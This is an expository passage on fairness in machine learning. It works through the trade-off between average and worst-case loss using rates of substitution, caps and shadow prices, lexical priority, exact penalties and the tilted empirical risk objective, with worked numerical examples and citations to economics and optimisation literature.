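When the rate of substitution is constant, the indifference curves are parallel straight lines. Bossert and Kamaga (2018), in *An axiomatization of the mixed utilitarian–maximin social welfare orderings*, identify principles that lead to this. They show that one set of conditions is equivalent to ranking outcomes by a continuous ordering of average and minimum utility alone. The set includes the Pigou–Dalton principle, which favours transfers from better-off to worse-off people. Adding cardinal full comparability makes the rate constant. This condition requires the ranking to stay the same when everyone's utility is converted to the same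 new scale, with a different unit and zero. Such a conversion can turn any unequal pair of average and worst-case losses into any other without changing the ratio at which a trade exchanges one for the other. A designer who must rank the converted pairs in the same way therefore has to use the same rate everywhere.

Schneider and Kim (2020), in *The utilitarian–maximin social welfare function and anomalies in social choice*, derive the same mixed function from different axioms. They report that the function explains some observed choices that violate standard social choice theory, so it may have some merit as a description of what people want.

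Still, a designer may reasonably think that the scale of the harm matters. Suppose they minimise A + 4M² instead of A + rM. For a small fall in M, they will now accept a rise in A of up to 8M times that fall, so the rate of substitution is 3.2 at X, 2.4 at Y and 2.08 at Z. The indifference curves bend because the designer becomes less willing to accept a higher average loss as the worst-off do better. On a smooth frontier, the designer chooses the point where −dA/dM = 8M. On the menu, the totals are 0.74, 0.48 and about 0.47, so the designer picks Z.

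If every loss is halved, the rates of substitution for the two steps remain 0.2 and 2, so a designer with a constant rate makes the same choice as before. The totals on the curved function become 0.21, 0.15 and about 0.17, so a designer who uses that function switches to Y. With less harm at stake, this designer no longer thinks the last improvement for the worst-off justifies the extra loss it causes.

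On any single convex frontier, a constant rate of substitution can select every point that a curved preference can, though the rate may need to be infinite. Liang and colleagues prove a similar result, that varying the weights in simple linear preferences recovers their whole frontier of accuracy and equality. A curved preference and its matching constant rate can select different points only when the frontier or the scale of harm changes.

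As the worst-case loss falls, some designers might accept a larger increase in average loss for each further unit of reduction, perhaps because they hope to eliminate the worst-case loss. The increase they would accept and the increase the frontier requires then both rise, and the two may be equal at several points. These designers can't stop at the first such point and have to compare the total increase they would accept with the total required to reach each one.

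### Should the worst-off count for more in good times or bad?

Hospitals ordinarily treat the sickest first, but in an emergency their guidelines favour the patients most likely to survive. Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, model this with a rate that depends on how well off society is. Higher numbers are better here, since they are chances of survival. Overall welfare v satisfies

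v = (1 − ρ(v)) × average + ρ(v) × minimum,

where ρ(v) is the weight on the worst-off patient and increases with v. Welfare appears on both sides because the weight depends on welfare and welfare depends on the weight.

A rule that simply switches between the utilitarian standard (maximize the average) and the Rawlsian standard (maximize the minimum) at some level of welfare can contradict itself. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 30% and 50%, and the only ventilator doubles the chances of whoever gets it. Treating the stronger patient gives chances of 30% and 100%, an average of 65%. Treating the weaker gives 60% and 50%, a minimum of 50%. Now suppose the hospital is utilitarian when welfare is below 60% and Rawlsian otherwise. If it applies the utilitarian standard, it treats the stronger patient, and the average of 65% means it should have applied the Rawlsian standard. If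 it applies the Rawlsian standard, it treats the weaker patient, and the minimum of 50% means it should have applied the utilitarian one.

A gradual weight avoids the contradiction. In the simplest version, ρ(v) = v, and the equation gives v = average / (1 + average − minimum). Treating the weaker patient scores 0.52 and treating the stronger scores 0.48, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. If the patients' initial chances are 6% and 10%, the scores are 0.11 and 0.12, and the stronger patient gets it. In both cases, helping the weaker patient lowers average survival by half a point for each point it adds to the minimum, so a constant rate would favor the same patient both times. The rate in this version is v/(1 − v). It is constant along each indifference curve but higher on curves with greater welfare.

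Triage practice is weaker evidence for a changing rate than it may seem, because an emergency also changes the frontier. In Echenique and colleagues' larger example, weak patients have a 10% chance of survival, strong patients have a 50% chance, and half of all patients can get a ventilator. Their criterion treats the weak first if they make up less than 18.75% of patients, and the strong first otherwise. A constant rate of 1 also switches, at 25%, because treating every weak patient lowers average survival more when there are more of them.

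Echenique and colleagues also axiomatise the opposite pattern, in which the worst-off get more priority when welfare is low. Early in a pandemic, for example, a government may vaccinate the most vulnerable first, then turn to efficiency once immunity is high. The function A + 4M² behaves similarly, and Rigobon suggests that high-consequence decisions, such as those in credit and criminal justice, call for more Rawlsian weight than trivial ones. Both patterns can be represented mathematically, and the choice between them depends on whether one regards inequality in a crisis as something to accept in order to save more people or as an extra burden on those with least.

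Other preferences change abruptly. *Balancing Lexicographic Fairness and a Utilitarian Objective with Application to Kidney Exchange* (2017) builds on a rule that maximises the utility of the worse-off of two classes while the gap between them is at most Δ, and total utility when the gap is larger. The rate of substitution is infinite up to the threshold and zero above it. The rationale is that a very large gap suggests helping the worse-off class would take too much from the other. Chen also describes the reverse, which is utilitarian while the gap is small and Rawlsian once it becomes severe. An advantage of such rules is that Δ is in the same units as utility, so a policymaker can interpret it more easily than λ.

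A third threshold rule, also from Echenique and colleagues, is Rawlsian until the worst-off person reaches an acceptable level and utilitarian after that. It selects Y from the menu when that level is set at a loss of 0.30. The rule is close to a cap on worst-case loss, but it can still rank models when none meets the cap.

### The people between the average and the worst

The preferences above that use only A and M ignore how losses are spread among everyone except the worst-off person. Suppose Model Y serves ten people, one of whom has a loss of 0.30. The other nine might each have a loss of 0.10, or three might have a loss of 0.29 and six a loss of 0.005. In both cases A is 0.12 and M is 0.30, so we can't use any rate of substitution, constant or changing, to distinguish a model with one badly served person from a model with four.

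A ranking by A and M can favour a change that most people would find perverse. Suppose three people's losses change from 0.40, 0.20 and 0.15 to 0.39, 0.35 and 0.01. The average stays at 0.25 and the maximum falls slightly, so every designer with a positive rate prefers the change. Yet the middle person's loss rises by 0.15, and nearly all the benefit goes to the person who was already best off. Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Kamaga (2020), in *Extreme values, means, and inequality measurement*, make this explicit in an axiom they call the composite transfer principle for bottom income. Under this axiom, any such change reduces inequality, however little the worst-off person gains, as long as the order of the three people stays the same.

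Bossert and colleagues acknowledge that measures of this type are coarse and defend them mainly as proxies for when data on the full distribution are missing. That defence hardly applies to a model builder, who can usually calculate the loss of every person in the test data. Objectives that use every person's loss are an obvious alternative.

The minimum also ignores how many people share the worst position. If a hospital has ten ventilators for eleven equally weak patients, treating ten of them doesn't raise the minimum. A designer who looks only at the average and the minimum will therefore give the ventilators to stronger patients, at any finite rate of substitution between the two. Taking the maximum loss over groups rather than individuals reduces the problem, because treating ten of the eleven lowers their group's average loss.

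Chen identifies the same weakness in threshold rules that use the minimum. When constraints hold down one party's utility, the rule gives that party as much as possible, after which its choice doesn't depend on how the other disadvantaged parties fare. Chen instead settles the utilities one at a time, starting with the lowest and giving each some priority over those above it, and switches to a utilitarian criterion once the next utility is more than Δ above the lowest. In prediction, a case that no model can get right could hold M fixed in the same way, leaving the second-worst-off person with no special protection.

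A and M also leave out the lowest loss each group could attain. Suppose this is 0.05 for one group and 0.35 for another. One model gives them losses of 0.12 and 0.40, and a second gives them 0.30 and 0.36. Minimax fairness selects the second model. Minimax regret, one of the criteria that Han and colleagues compare, selects the first, because it minimises the largest excess over a group's lowest attainable loss. That excess is 0.07 under the first model and 0.25 under the second. A designer who prefers minimax regret can't express that preference as a rate between average and worst-case loss, because it also depends on each group's lowest attainable loss.

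## In what sense does minimax fairness amount to an infinite rate?

Rigobon's objection that treating maximum loss as a constraint assumes an infinite rate of substitution is partly right. A designer who cares only about worst-case loss has an infinite rate, but one who caps worst-case loss has an infinite rate only at the cap. A designer who deploys the minimax model may have a modest rate, because on many frontiers a finite rate leads to the same model.

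### Pure minimax, lexical priority and caps

The earlier menu contained X (A = 0.10, M = 0.40), Y (0.12, 0.30) and Z (0.20, 0.26). We can add a fourth model, W, with the same worst-case loss as Z but a higher average loss of 0.35.

| Rule | Choice | Rate of substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Pure minimax | Z or W | Infinite everywhere |
| Lexical priority, worst-case loss first | Z | No upper limit, but zero for a tie |
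| Cap of 0.30 on worst-case loss | Y | Infinite for getting under the cap, zero below it |
| Constant rate of 3 | Z | 3 |

Pure minimax ranks models by M alone, so its indifference curves are horizontal. Rigobon's phrase describes this case exactly. The designer accepts any rise in A for the smallest fall in M. They would also accept a rise in A with no fall in M, because they have no reason to prefer Z to W. Diana and colleagues raise this problem, noting that there may be many minimax models with different overall error rates.

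Under lexical priority, the designer ranks by M and uses A only to break ties, so Z beats W. This designer also accepts any rise in A for the smallest fall in M, but never accepts a rise in A unless M falls. If two models have different worst-case losses, a high enough constant rate r favours the one with the lower M, and if their worst-case losses are equal, every finite r favours the one with the lower A. So if "infinite rate" means the limit of increasing finite rates, it means lexical priority, not pure minimax.

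A cap expresses a very different preference. With a cap of 0.30, the designer rejects X whatever its average loss and prefers Y to Z. Below the cap the indifference curves are vertical, so the designer would refuse to move from Y to Z even if Z's average loss were 0.1201, although the worst-served person's loss would fall by 0.04. The designer therefore gives the worst-off person unlimited weight when their loss is 0.31 and no extra weight when it is 0.29.

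The cap and lexical priority coincide when γ is the lowest worst-case loss that any model can reach, here 0.26. Diana and colleagues present this as an advantage of their capped problem, because it selects the minimax model with the lowest overall error. They add that a small increase in γ can sometimes lower overall error a lot. Only someone with a finite rate would loosen the cap for that reason, so this second advantage is an argument for trading worst-case loss against overall error, even though Rigobon's criticism seems to fit their method best.

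Ties between minimax models can also be broken without the average. Rigobon proved that, under mild conditions, the models that minimise the tilted objective approach a minimax model as λ goes to infinity. Where several models tie, he conjectures that the limit follows leximax, which compares the largest losses first, then the second largest, and so on. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* applies this ordering to groups. Suppose one model gives three people losses of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25. Lexical priority with the average as tie-breaker selects the first model, while leximax selects the second because its second-largest loss is lower.

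### Why lexical priority has no utility function

A designer with lexical priority has no indifference curves, because no two different pairs (A, M) rank equally. No single score can represent such a ranking over the whole plane. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, prove this for two goods that each vary continuously between 0 and 1, and credit the result to a 1954 footnote by Gérard Debreu.

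In terms of losses, the proof runs as follows. Suppose a score u does represent the ranking, with higher scores for better pairs.

1. For any value of M, the pair with A = 0 is better than the pair with A = 1, so there is a gap between their two scores. Every such gap contains a rational number, meaning a ratio of two whole numbers.
2. If M is lower, even the pair with A = 1 beats every pair with a higher M. The gaps for different values of M therefore never overlap, and each value of M has a rational number of its own.
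3. The values of M between 0 and 1 outnumber the rational numbers, as Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century. There aren't enough rational numbers to go round, so no such score exists.

The obstacle disappears when the number of options is finite. Osborne and Rubinstein show that every preference over a finite set has a utility function, and they illustrate this with a cinema of 40 rows and 50 columns. A customer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. The score 50 × row − column + 1 ranks all 2,000 seats correctly. One row is worth 50 columns in this score, which is a finite rate, and any rate above 49 would give the same ranking.

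The same is true of a designer whose losses come in steps. If every group has 100 members and the loss counts mistakes, worst-case loss changes in steps of 0.01, while average loss differs by at most 1 between models. Any rate above 100 then ranks the models exactly as lexical priority does. If the designer can also choose lotteries over models, worst-case loss can take values between these steps, and Debreu's result applies again.

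Lexical priority is coherent and easy to follow despite Debreu's result. Chipman (1960), in *The Foundations of Utility*, showed that preferences in general can be represented by lists of numbers, ordered like words in a dictionary, instead of by single numbers. The designer's list is M followed by A. A computer can find the lowest attainable M, hold it there, and then minimise A. But a designer who ranks models this way can't say how much average loss a unit of worst-case loss is worth, because any finite amount would be too low.

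### Frontiers where only an infinite rate will do

Whether a finite rate can lead to the minimax model depends on how steeply average loss rises at the Rawlsian end of the frontier. Suppose the frontier is

A = A₀ − c√(M − Mmin),

where Mmin is the lowest attainable worst-case loss, A₀ is the average loss there, and c is a positive constant. A designer with a constant rate r stops where c / (2√(M − Mmin)) = r, and so

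M − Mmin = (c/2r)².

When r doubles, the remaining distance to Mmin falls by three quarters, but it stays above zero for every finite r. Rigobon's claim holds fully on this frontier, because only a designer with an infinite rate chooses the minimax model.

Curves like this one arise in ordinary prediction. In the earlier example of a credit file, 80% of the applicants who have it repay in Group 1 and 60% in Group 2. Suppose the groups are the same size, the designer must predict one repayment chance h for everyone with the file, and the loss is squared error. A group in which a share q repays then has an average loss of q(1 − q) + (h − q)². Group 2 is harder to predict, and its loss is the larger one at every prediction from 60% to 70%. The frontier is

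A = 0.22 − 0.2√(M − 0.24) + (M − 0.24),

which is the curve above with a small extra term. The designer's best prediction is 0.6 + 0.1/(1 + r).

| Rate r | Prediction | Worst-case loss M | Average loss A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0.2500 | 0.2100 |
| 1 | 65% | 0.2425 | 0.2125 |
| 9 | 61% | 0.2401 | 0.2181 |
| 99 | 60.1% | 0.240001 | 0.219801 |
| Infinite | 60% | 0.24 | 0.22 |

A prediction of 60% minimizes Group 2's loss, so a small move away from it adds little to that loss. Raising the prediction to 61% adds 0.0001 to Group 2's loss and lowers the average loss by 0.0019, which is 19 times as much. Raising it to 60.5% lowers the average loss by 39 times what it adds to Group 2's. The ratio grows without limit as the move gets smaller, so at any finite rate, some move away from 60% is worthwhile.

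Geoffrion (1967), in *Proper Efficiency and the Theory of Vector Maximization*, calls a point on the frontier properly efficient if the possible gains in one goal, per unit lost in another, stay below some finite bound. He proved that for convex problems, these are exactly the points that a designer can reach by maximising a weighted sum of the goals with strictly positive weights. The 60% prediction is improperly efficient, so a designer cannot reach it with any finite rate.

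Geoffrion wanted to exclude improperly efficient points as anomalies. He thought they were clearly undesirable for anyone who still wanted more of the good whose gains were unbounded. That reasoning won't persuade a designer who gives worst-case loss lexical priority. Such a designer wants a lower average loss but wouldn't accept any increase in worst-case loss to get it. Anyone who calls the minimax point an anomaly is already assuming that enough of one good can make up for a small loss of the other.

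The disagreement has little practical effect in this example, because high finite rates come so close to the minimax model. Geoffrion also showed that, under conditions that convex problems usually satisfy, every improperly efficient outcome is the limit of properly efficient ones. When losses lie between 0 and 1, average loss can't fall by more than 1, so a designer with rate r never accepts a worst-case loss more than 1/r above the minimum. In the credit example, a designer whose rate is 9 would prefer a prediction of 61%, but deploying the minimax model instead would raise A + 9M, the quantity they minimize, by only 0.001, a difference that few datasets are large enough to detect.

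### Frontiers where a finite rate is enough

Suppose now that 40% of Group 2 repay instead of 60%, and everything else stays the same. The utilitarian predicts 60%, which gives Group 1 a loss of 0.20 and Group 2 a loss of 0.28. The minimax designer predicts 50%, which gives both groups a loss of 0.25. Raising the prediction from there increases Group 2's loss, because 50% is already too high for that group. Average loss falls by at most one unit for each unit added to Group 2's loss. Any designer with a rate of 1 or more therefore predicts 50%, just as a designer with an infinite rate would.

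The two versions of the example match Liang and colleagues' distinction between skewed and balanced inputs. With skewed inputs and a smooth loss such as squared error, small moves away from the minimax model barely hurt the worse-off group, so the required rate is usually infinite. With balanced inputs, a small move immediately hurts one of the groups, so a finite rate is usually enough.

A general test comes from research on regularisation, which adds a small multiple of one function to another before minimising. Friedlander and Tseng (2006), in *Exact Regularization of Convex Programs*, asked when a minimiser of f + δφ also minimises f. If f is worst-case loss, φ is average loss and δ is 1/r, they were asking when a finite rate selects a minimax model. They proved that it does if and only if the problem "minimise A while holding M at its minimum" has a Lagrange multiplier μ\*, a finite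 limit on how much A can fall per unit increase in M. Every rate above μ\* then selects exactly the models that lexical priority selects. Their example in which no multiplier exists comes from a different branch of optimisation, but its trade-off curve reduces to A = 1 − √M + M, which has the same square root as the credit file's curve.

When the frontier consists of straight segments, some finite rate always selects the minimax outcome. *Exact regularization of linear programs* (Friedlander, 2005) showed that problems with linear goals and linear constraints always have positive values of δ for which a solution is best on the first goal and, among those tied for best, best on the second. A designer who chooses among lotteries over a finite set of models has a problem of this kind, which is why any rate above 2 selects Z on the menu.

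A dataset of n people has at most 2ⁿ different sets of yes-or-no predictions, so if the loss counts mistakes and the designer allows lotteries, the frontier on that dataset has finitely many corners. Some finite rate is then always enough to reach the minimax model, even with skewed inputs.

Finite rates can still be very high. In six linear problems that Friedlander and Tseng generated at random, the largest value of δ that their method guaranteed ranged from 0.00015 to 0.21, which corresponds to rates from about 5 to 6,700. Those problems were not about fairness, and the figures depend on the units of the two goals. In a fairness problem, a threshold of 6,700 would be infinite for most purposes, but a threshold of 2 would be well within the range of ordinary moral disagreement.

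To tell whether a company that deploys Z puts absolute priority on the worst-off, an outsider would have to see it choose again on a frontier where the last step towards the minimax model is much steeper.

### The shadow price of a cap

A designer can also use a cap only to trace the curve, as Diana and colleagues do. *eps-Constraint Method for Multiobjective Optimization*, an example program from the optimisation software company GAMS, applies the same technique to any set of goals. It uses lexical priority to find the range of limits worth trying, since otherwise it might give W instead of Z as the minimax end of the menu. A designer who uses a cap or lexical priority in this way takes a moral position only when choosing a point.

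The choice of a cap then implies a rate. Let A(γ) be the lowest average loss attainable under a cap of γ. To find it, the designer minimises A + μ(M − γ), where μ is a price on worst-case loss, and adjusts μ until the solution just meets the cap. On a smooth convex frontier the solution satisfies

μ = −dA/dM at M = γ.

This μ is the shadow price, the amount by which average loss falls per unit that the designer loosens the cap. It is also the rate of trade-off along the frontier at that point, so a cap of γ and a constant rate of r = μ lead to the same model. *Variational Properties of Value Functions* (Aravkin, Burke and Friedlander, 2012) studies this link between a problem's best value and its multipliers for a broad class of convex problems, including some outside the standard theory.

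On the earlier curve A(M) = 0.10 + 2.5(0.40 − M)², the shadow price is 5(0.40 − γ). A designer who looks at the curve and picks a cap of γ = 0.30 acts like someone with a rate of 0.5, although the software treats the cap as absolute. If they then tighten the cap to 0.25, their implied rate rises to 0.75. Rigobon's criticism fails for designers who choose caps this way, because in choosing γ they decide how much average loss to accept for the sake of the worst-off. Their implied rate is finite unless they choose the very end of a curve like the credit file's.

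If the curve has corners, a cap determines the rate less exactly. On the menu, a cap of 0.30 is consistent with any rate between 0.2 and 2. If lotteries are available, a cap of 0.35 gives an equal mix of X and Y. A designer with a constant rate would choose that mix only if their rate were exactly 0.2, and even then they would be indifferent between the mix, X and Y. A designer who insists on 0.35 must have a rate that changes along the segment, or a reason to care about 0.35 in particular.

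The designer could instead cap average loss and minimise worst-case loss. On the smooth curve, a cap of 0.125 on A selects the same model as a cap of 0.30 on M, and its shadow price is 2, the inverse of the 0.5 for the cap on M. If every constraint implied an infinite rate, a designer who capped A would care infinitely more about the average and one who capped M would care infinitely more about the worst case, even though both deploy the same model and may have chosen it from the same chart.

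Even a cap that the designer never intends to break doesn't need an infinite rate to enforce it. Suppose the designer drops the cap and instead minimises

A + σ × max(0, M − γ),

so that each unit of worst-case loss above γ adds σ to the total. Optimisers call this an exact penalty if it gives the same solution as the cap. Friedlander and Tseng proved that for convex problems it does so whenever σ is above the shadow price. With γ = 0.30, the menu's shadow price is 0.2, so a penalty of 0.21 is enough to make the designer choose Y over X. When several groups press against the cap at once, each has its own shadow price. The penalty then has to exceed their sum if it applies to the largest excess, or only the highest of them if it applies to every group's excess separately.

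If the penalty squares the excess over the cap, the rate of substitution is zero at the cap and rises gradually above it, so the designer always slightly exceeds a binding cap. On the smooth curve, with γ = 0.30 and a penalty of 50(M − 0.30)², the designer chooses a worst-case loss of about 0.305.

Diana and colleagues' algorithm also works with finite weights. In their proof, the regulator needs to give a group an extra weight of at most 1/ε to keep its loss within ε of the cap. If a group's loss exceeded the cap by more than ε, a weight of 1/ε would add more than 1 to the learner's objective, which is more than the learner could gain by lowering the average loss. A weight of 100 is therefore enough to keep every group's loss within 0.01 of the cap.

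### Fixing the cap before seeing the curve

Rigobon's criticism is strongest against a designer who sets γ in advance and won't revise it, because this designer doesn't know what rate the cap will imply. Suppose a company adopts a cap of 0.30 for two products. The first has the smooth curve above, which gives a shadow price of 0.5. The second has a curve four times as steep, A(M) = 0.10 + 10(0.40 − M)², which gives a shadow price of 2. The company accepts four times as much extra average loss for the last unit of protection in the second product, although it never decided that that product's users deserve more protection.

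A cap can also be too loose. If the company had chosen a cap of 0.45, the utilitarian's model would meet it with a worst-case loss of 0.40, and the company would stop there. On the first curve, it could have lowered worst-case loss to 0.38 by adding 0.001 to the average loss. A cap of 0.15 would be too tight, because no model on that curve meets it.

A fixed cap can also keep the worst-off from benefiting when the technology improves. Suppose better data shift the first curve to A(M) = 0.10 + 2.5(0.38 − M)², so that the same average loss now comes with a worst-case loss 0.02 lower. With the cap still at 0.30, average loss falls from 0.125 to 0.116 and worst-case loss stays at 0.30. A designer with a constant rate of 0.5 lowers worst-case loss from 0.30 to 0.28 and leaves average loss at 0.125, so the whole improvement goes to the worst-off. In this example, the cap protects the worst-off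 less than a finite rate does, even though it supposedly gives them infinite priority.

There can still be good reasons to fix a cap early. Some harms have a threshold. If a model recommends drug doses, errors below a certain size may be harmless and larger ones dangerous, so a sharp change in priority at that size would reflect the drug's effects. On some moral theories, the worst-off also have a claim that gains to others can't outweigh.

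Another reason is that other people can check a cap. A regulator can test whether a deployed model keeps every group's loss below 0.30 by examining that model alone. Checking that a company stopped where the rate of substitution reached 0.5 requires knowing which other models it could have built, and the company has an interest in claiming that those models would have raised average loss a lot. A company that can revise its cap after seeing the frontier can also justify loosening it whenever protecting people would raise average loss a lot. Committing to a cap early prevents this, but it also prevents revisions for good reasons.

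The exact penalty is a compromise in which the designer announces both a cap and a maximum shadow price σ before seeing any curve. With a cap of 0.30 and a σ of 0.8, the company keeps to the cap on its first product, where the shadow price is 0.5. On the second product the shadow price at the cap is 2, so the company stops at a worst-case loss of 0.36, where the shadow price reaches 0.8.

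## What rates are implied by objectives that lie between the average and the worst case?

Caps and penalties both change priorities at a particular level of worst-case loss. A designer can instead minimise a single smooth formula in which a person's weight rises gradually with their loss. Rigobon used such a formula to trace the curves for individuals described earlier. The formula implies a rate of substitution for every pair of people, although it doesn't state one explicitly. For the same two people, the worse-off person might count 1.65 times as much as the other or 148 times as much, depending on one setting in the formula.

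### The tilted objective

For a model that gives n people the losses ℓ₁, …, ℓₙ, the objective is

L(λ) = (1/λ) log { [exp(λℓ₁) + … + exp(λℓₙ)] / n },

where log is the natural logarithm and λ, the tilt parameter, is positive. The exponential stretches large losses more than small ones, and the logarithm converts the result back to the original scale. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, had already proposed the formula as a general training method. Rigobon's main additions were a moral reading of it and a stronger convergence theorem.

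When λ is near 0, the exponential is almost a straight line over the range of the losses, so L is close to average loss. When λ is large, the largest loss dominates the sum and L approaches worst-case loss. The table below gives the values for three of the models that served Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev, with the lowest in each column in bold.

| | Average loss A | L if λ = 0.1 | L if λ = 0.25 | L if λ = 1 | Worst-case loss M |
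|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **3** | **3.47** | 4.26 | 6.62 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 3.25 | 3.50 | **3.94** | 5.63 | 7 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 4.08 | 4.20 | **4.82** | **6** |

L is never above M, and because the largest loss alone contributes exp(λM)/n to the mean, L is at most log(n)/λ below M. The model with the lowest L therefore has a worst-case loss at most log(n)/λ above the lowest attainable. With four people and λ = 100, that bound is 0.014. With 10,000 people it is 0.092, which is a lot if losses run from 0 to 1.

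Even if L approaches A and M for each fixed model, the model that minimises L need not approach one that minimises A or M when there are infinitely many to choose from. Rigobon's convergence theorem rules this out if the loss is continuous and the sets of possible outcomes and predictions are closed and bounded. It also shows that the chosen model approaches a utilitarian one as λ goes to 0. Logistic regression meets these conditions if the designer limits the size of its coefficients.

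Raising λ without limit can lead to a different model than raising the rate of substitution r without limit. In the earlier example of two tied minimax models, a designer using any finite r chooses the model with losses of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, but a designer who minimises L switches to the one with losses of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.25 once λ exceeds about 12.2. Rigobon's leximax conjecture holds for any finite set of models, because when two models' losses are ordered from largest to smallest, the first difference outweighs all later ones at a high enough λ.

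### A risk-averse person behind a veil

Rawls asked which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Rigobon applies a weaker version of this to prediction, in which someone has an equal chance of being any of the n people in the data. They know how the loss is measured, but not which record is theirs. If a loss of ℓ does them exp(λℓ) of harm, the model that minimises their expected harm is the one that minimises L.

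L is then the certain loss that this person would find as bad as the gamble. For an even chance of losing 0 or 1, the average loss is 0.5, while L is 0.62 if λ is 1 and 0.93 if λ is 10. Economists call λ the person's constant absolute risk aversion. "Constant" means that adding the same amount to every loss under every model never changes the person's choice.

As Rigobon points out, someone who minimises L is in a sense still a utilitarian. They add up everyone's harm with equal weight, but measure harm as exp(λℓ) instead of ℓ. On this reading, a utilitarian and a near-Rawlsian agree that everyone's harm counts equally but disagree about how fast harm grows with loss.

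### The rate between two people

If person i's loss changes by a small amount, L changes by wᵢ times that amount, where

wᵢ = exp(λℓᵢ) / [exp(λℓ₁) + … + exp(λℓₙ)].

These weights add up to one. Dividing one person's weight by another's cancels the sum and leaves

wᵢ / wⱼ = exp(λ(ℓᵢ − ℓⱼ)).

For small changes, this ratio is the largest rise in j's loss that the designer accepts for each unit fall in i's loss. It depends only on λ times the gap between the two losses.

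| Gap between the two losses | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.65 | 2.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 12.2 | 148 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 148 | 22,026 |

The largest rates in the table exaggerate how much one person can be asked to bear. Suppose λ is 10 and two people have losses of 1.0 and 0.5, so the rate is 148. To lower the worse-off person's loss by 0.1, the designer would let the other person's loss rise from 0.5 to at most about 0.955. That is only about 4.6 units of added loss for each unit removed, because the rate falls quickly as the gap between the two losses narrows.

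The designer would accept a larger total increase in loss if many people shared it. For the same fall from 1.0 to 0.9, the designer would let 54 people's losses rise from 0.5 to 0.6, but not 55 people's. A strict Rawlsian would accept the change however many people's losses rose. Rigobon describes training on this objective as following a relaxed version of Rawls's principle, because a large enough benefit to others can justify harming the worst-off, though the benefit required grows rapidly with λ.

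### From tilt to a rate of substitution

The earlier formula r = p(w − 1) converts these weights into a rate between average and worst-case loss, where p is the worst-off group's share of the population and w is the weight of one of its members relative to anyone else. If everyone in the group has a loss 0.5 above everyone else's and λ is 10, w is about 148. The rate r is then about 15 if the group is a tenth of the population, but only about 0.15 if it is one person in 1,000.

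λ would have to be about 13.8 for r to reach 1 for that single person, and about 27.6 for one person in a million. This may partly explain why raising λ did so little for the worst-off individual on three of Rigobon's five datasets. A person who is given 148 times the weight of another can still have little influence over a model trained on many thousands of people.

The earlier menu had X (A = 0.10, M = 0.40), Y (0.12, 0.30) and Z (0.20, 0.26). Suppose that in each option 10% of people have the worst-case loss and the rest all have the same lower loss. A designer who minimises L then chooses X if λ is below about 4.1, Y if λ is between 4.1 and about 24, and Z if λ is above that.

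For Ana and the others, the switches happen at much lower values of λ, about 0.12 and 0.37. A λ of 1 therefore selects the Rawlsian's model in that table but the utilitarian's model on the menu. Losses reach 8 in the table and only 0.40 on the menu, so the gaps that λ multiplies are much larger in the table. A reader who sees "λ = 1" in a report can't tell what the designer's priorities were without also knowing the unit of loss.

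For the same reason, the implied rate changes with the scale of the losses. Halving every loss has the same effect on the choice as halving λ. A designer whose λ is 5 chooses Y on the menu but would choose X if every loss were half as large, whereas a designer with a constant r would make the same choice in both cases. This fits Rigobon's view that consequential decisions call for more Rawlsian weight, provided that the loss measures harm on the same scale for trivial and serious decisions.

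### An adversary who pays to reweight people

The objective has an equivalent form that involves no exponentials. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, write it as

L(λ) = max over w of { Σ wᵢℓᵢ − (1/λ) Σ wᵢ log(n wᵢ) },

where the weights wᵢ can't be negative and must add up to one. Imagine an adversary who wants the model to look as bad as possible. They can shift weight towards people with high losses, but they pay a cost for departing from equal weights. The cost is 1/λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of weights is from another.

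Suppose three people have losses of 1, 2 and 3, and λ is 1. The adversary does best with weights of 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, the same weights that the exponential formula gives. They raise the weighted average loss from 2 to 2.58, and subtracting the reweighting penalty of 0.27 leaves 2.31. When λ is near 0, the penalty is so large that the adversary keeps the weights nearly equal. As λ goes to infinity, the penalty vanishes and all the weight goes to the worst-off person. The regulator in Diana and colleagues' minimax algorithm, described earlier, plays a similar role but faces no penalty.

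This form also gives a reason to tilt that is unrelated to fairness. The people a model serves after deployment may differ from those in the training data, and the adversary's weights represent populations with more of the people the model serves badly. A company might raise λ only to protect itself against such a shift, so its choice of λ doesn't necessarily reflect how much it cares about the worst-off.

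### Missing the frontier

In the earlier example of a tilted objective that misses the frontier, the designer's choice between losses of (1, 2, 3) and (0.5, 2.75, 2.75) depends on λ.

| Losses | Average | Maximum | L if λ = 1 | L if λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | 2 | 3 | **2.31** | 2.78 |
| (0.5, 2.75, 2.75) | 2 | 2.75 | 2.40 | **2.67** |

The designer switches to the second model when λ reaches about 2.4. Rigobon gives this example in a footnote but reverses the order, stating that (0.5, 2.75, 2.75) scores better at small λ and worse at large λ. His conclusion that the objective can miss the frontier is still right.

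This happens because, for small λ, L is approximately A + (λ/2) × the variance of the losses. The variance is 0.67 for (1, 2, 3) and 1.125 for (0.5, 2.75, 2.75). The second is larger mostly because one person in that model does unusually well. A designer with a small λ trades the average against the spread of everyone's losses, including the spread among people who are well served.

Suppose instead that the second model's losses are (0.4, 2.75, 2.75), which have both a lower average and a lower maximum than (1, 2, 3). The designer chooses this model at λ = 0.1 and λ = 5, but chooses (1, 2, 3) at λ = 1. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 therefore worsens both the average and the worst case.

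A theorem by Li and colleagues rules this out for a restricted class of simple models. It states that, for these models, raising λ never lowers average loss or raises maximum loss. The last step of their proof holds for models with one parameter but not, in general, for models with several. They also stated that the ordinary variance of the losses falls as λ rises. The 2021 article has a narrower result, in which the variance is calculated with the tilted weights and falls for a small enough rise in λ. A designer who traces a frontier by raising λ should therefore plot A and M for every model and discard any that another model beats on both.

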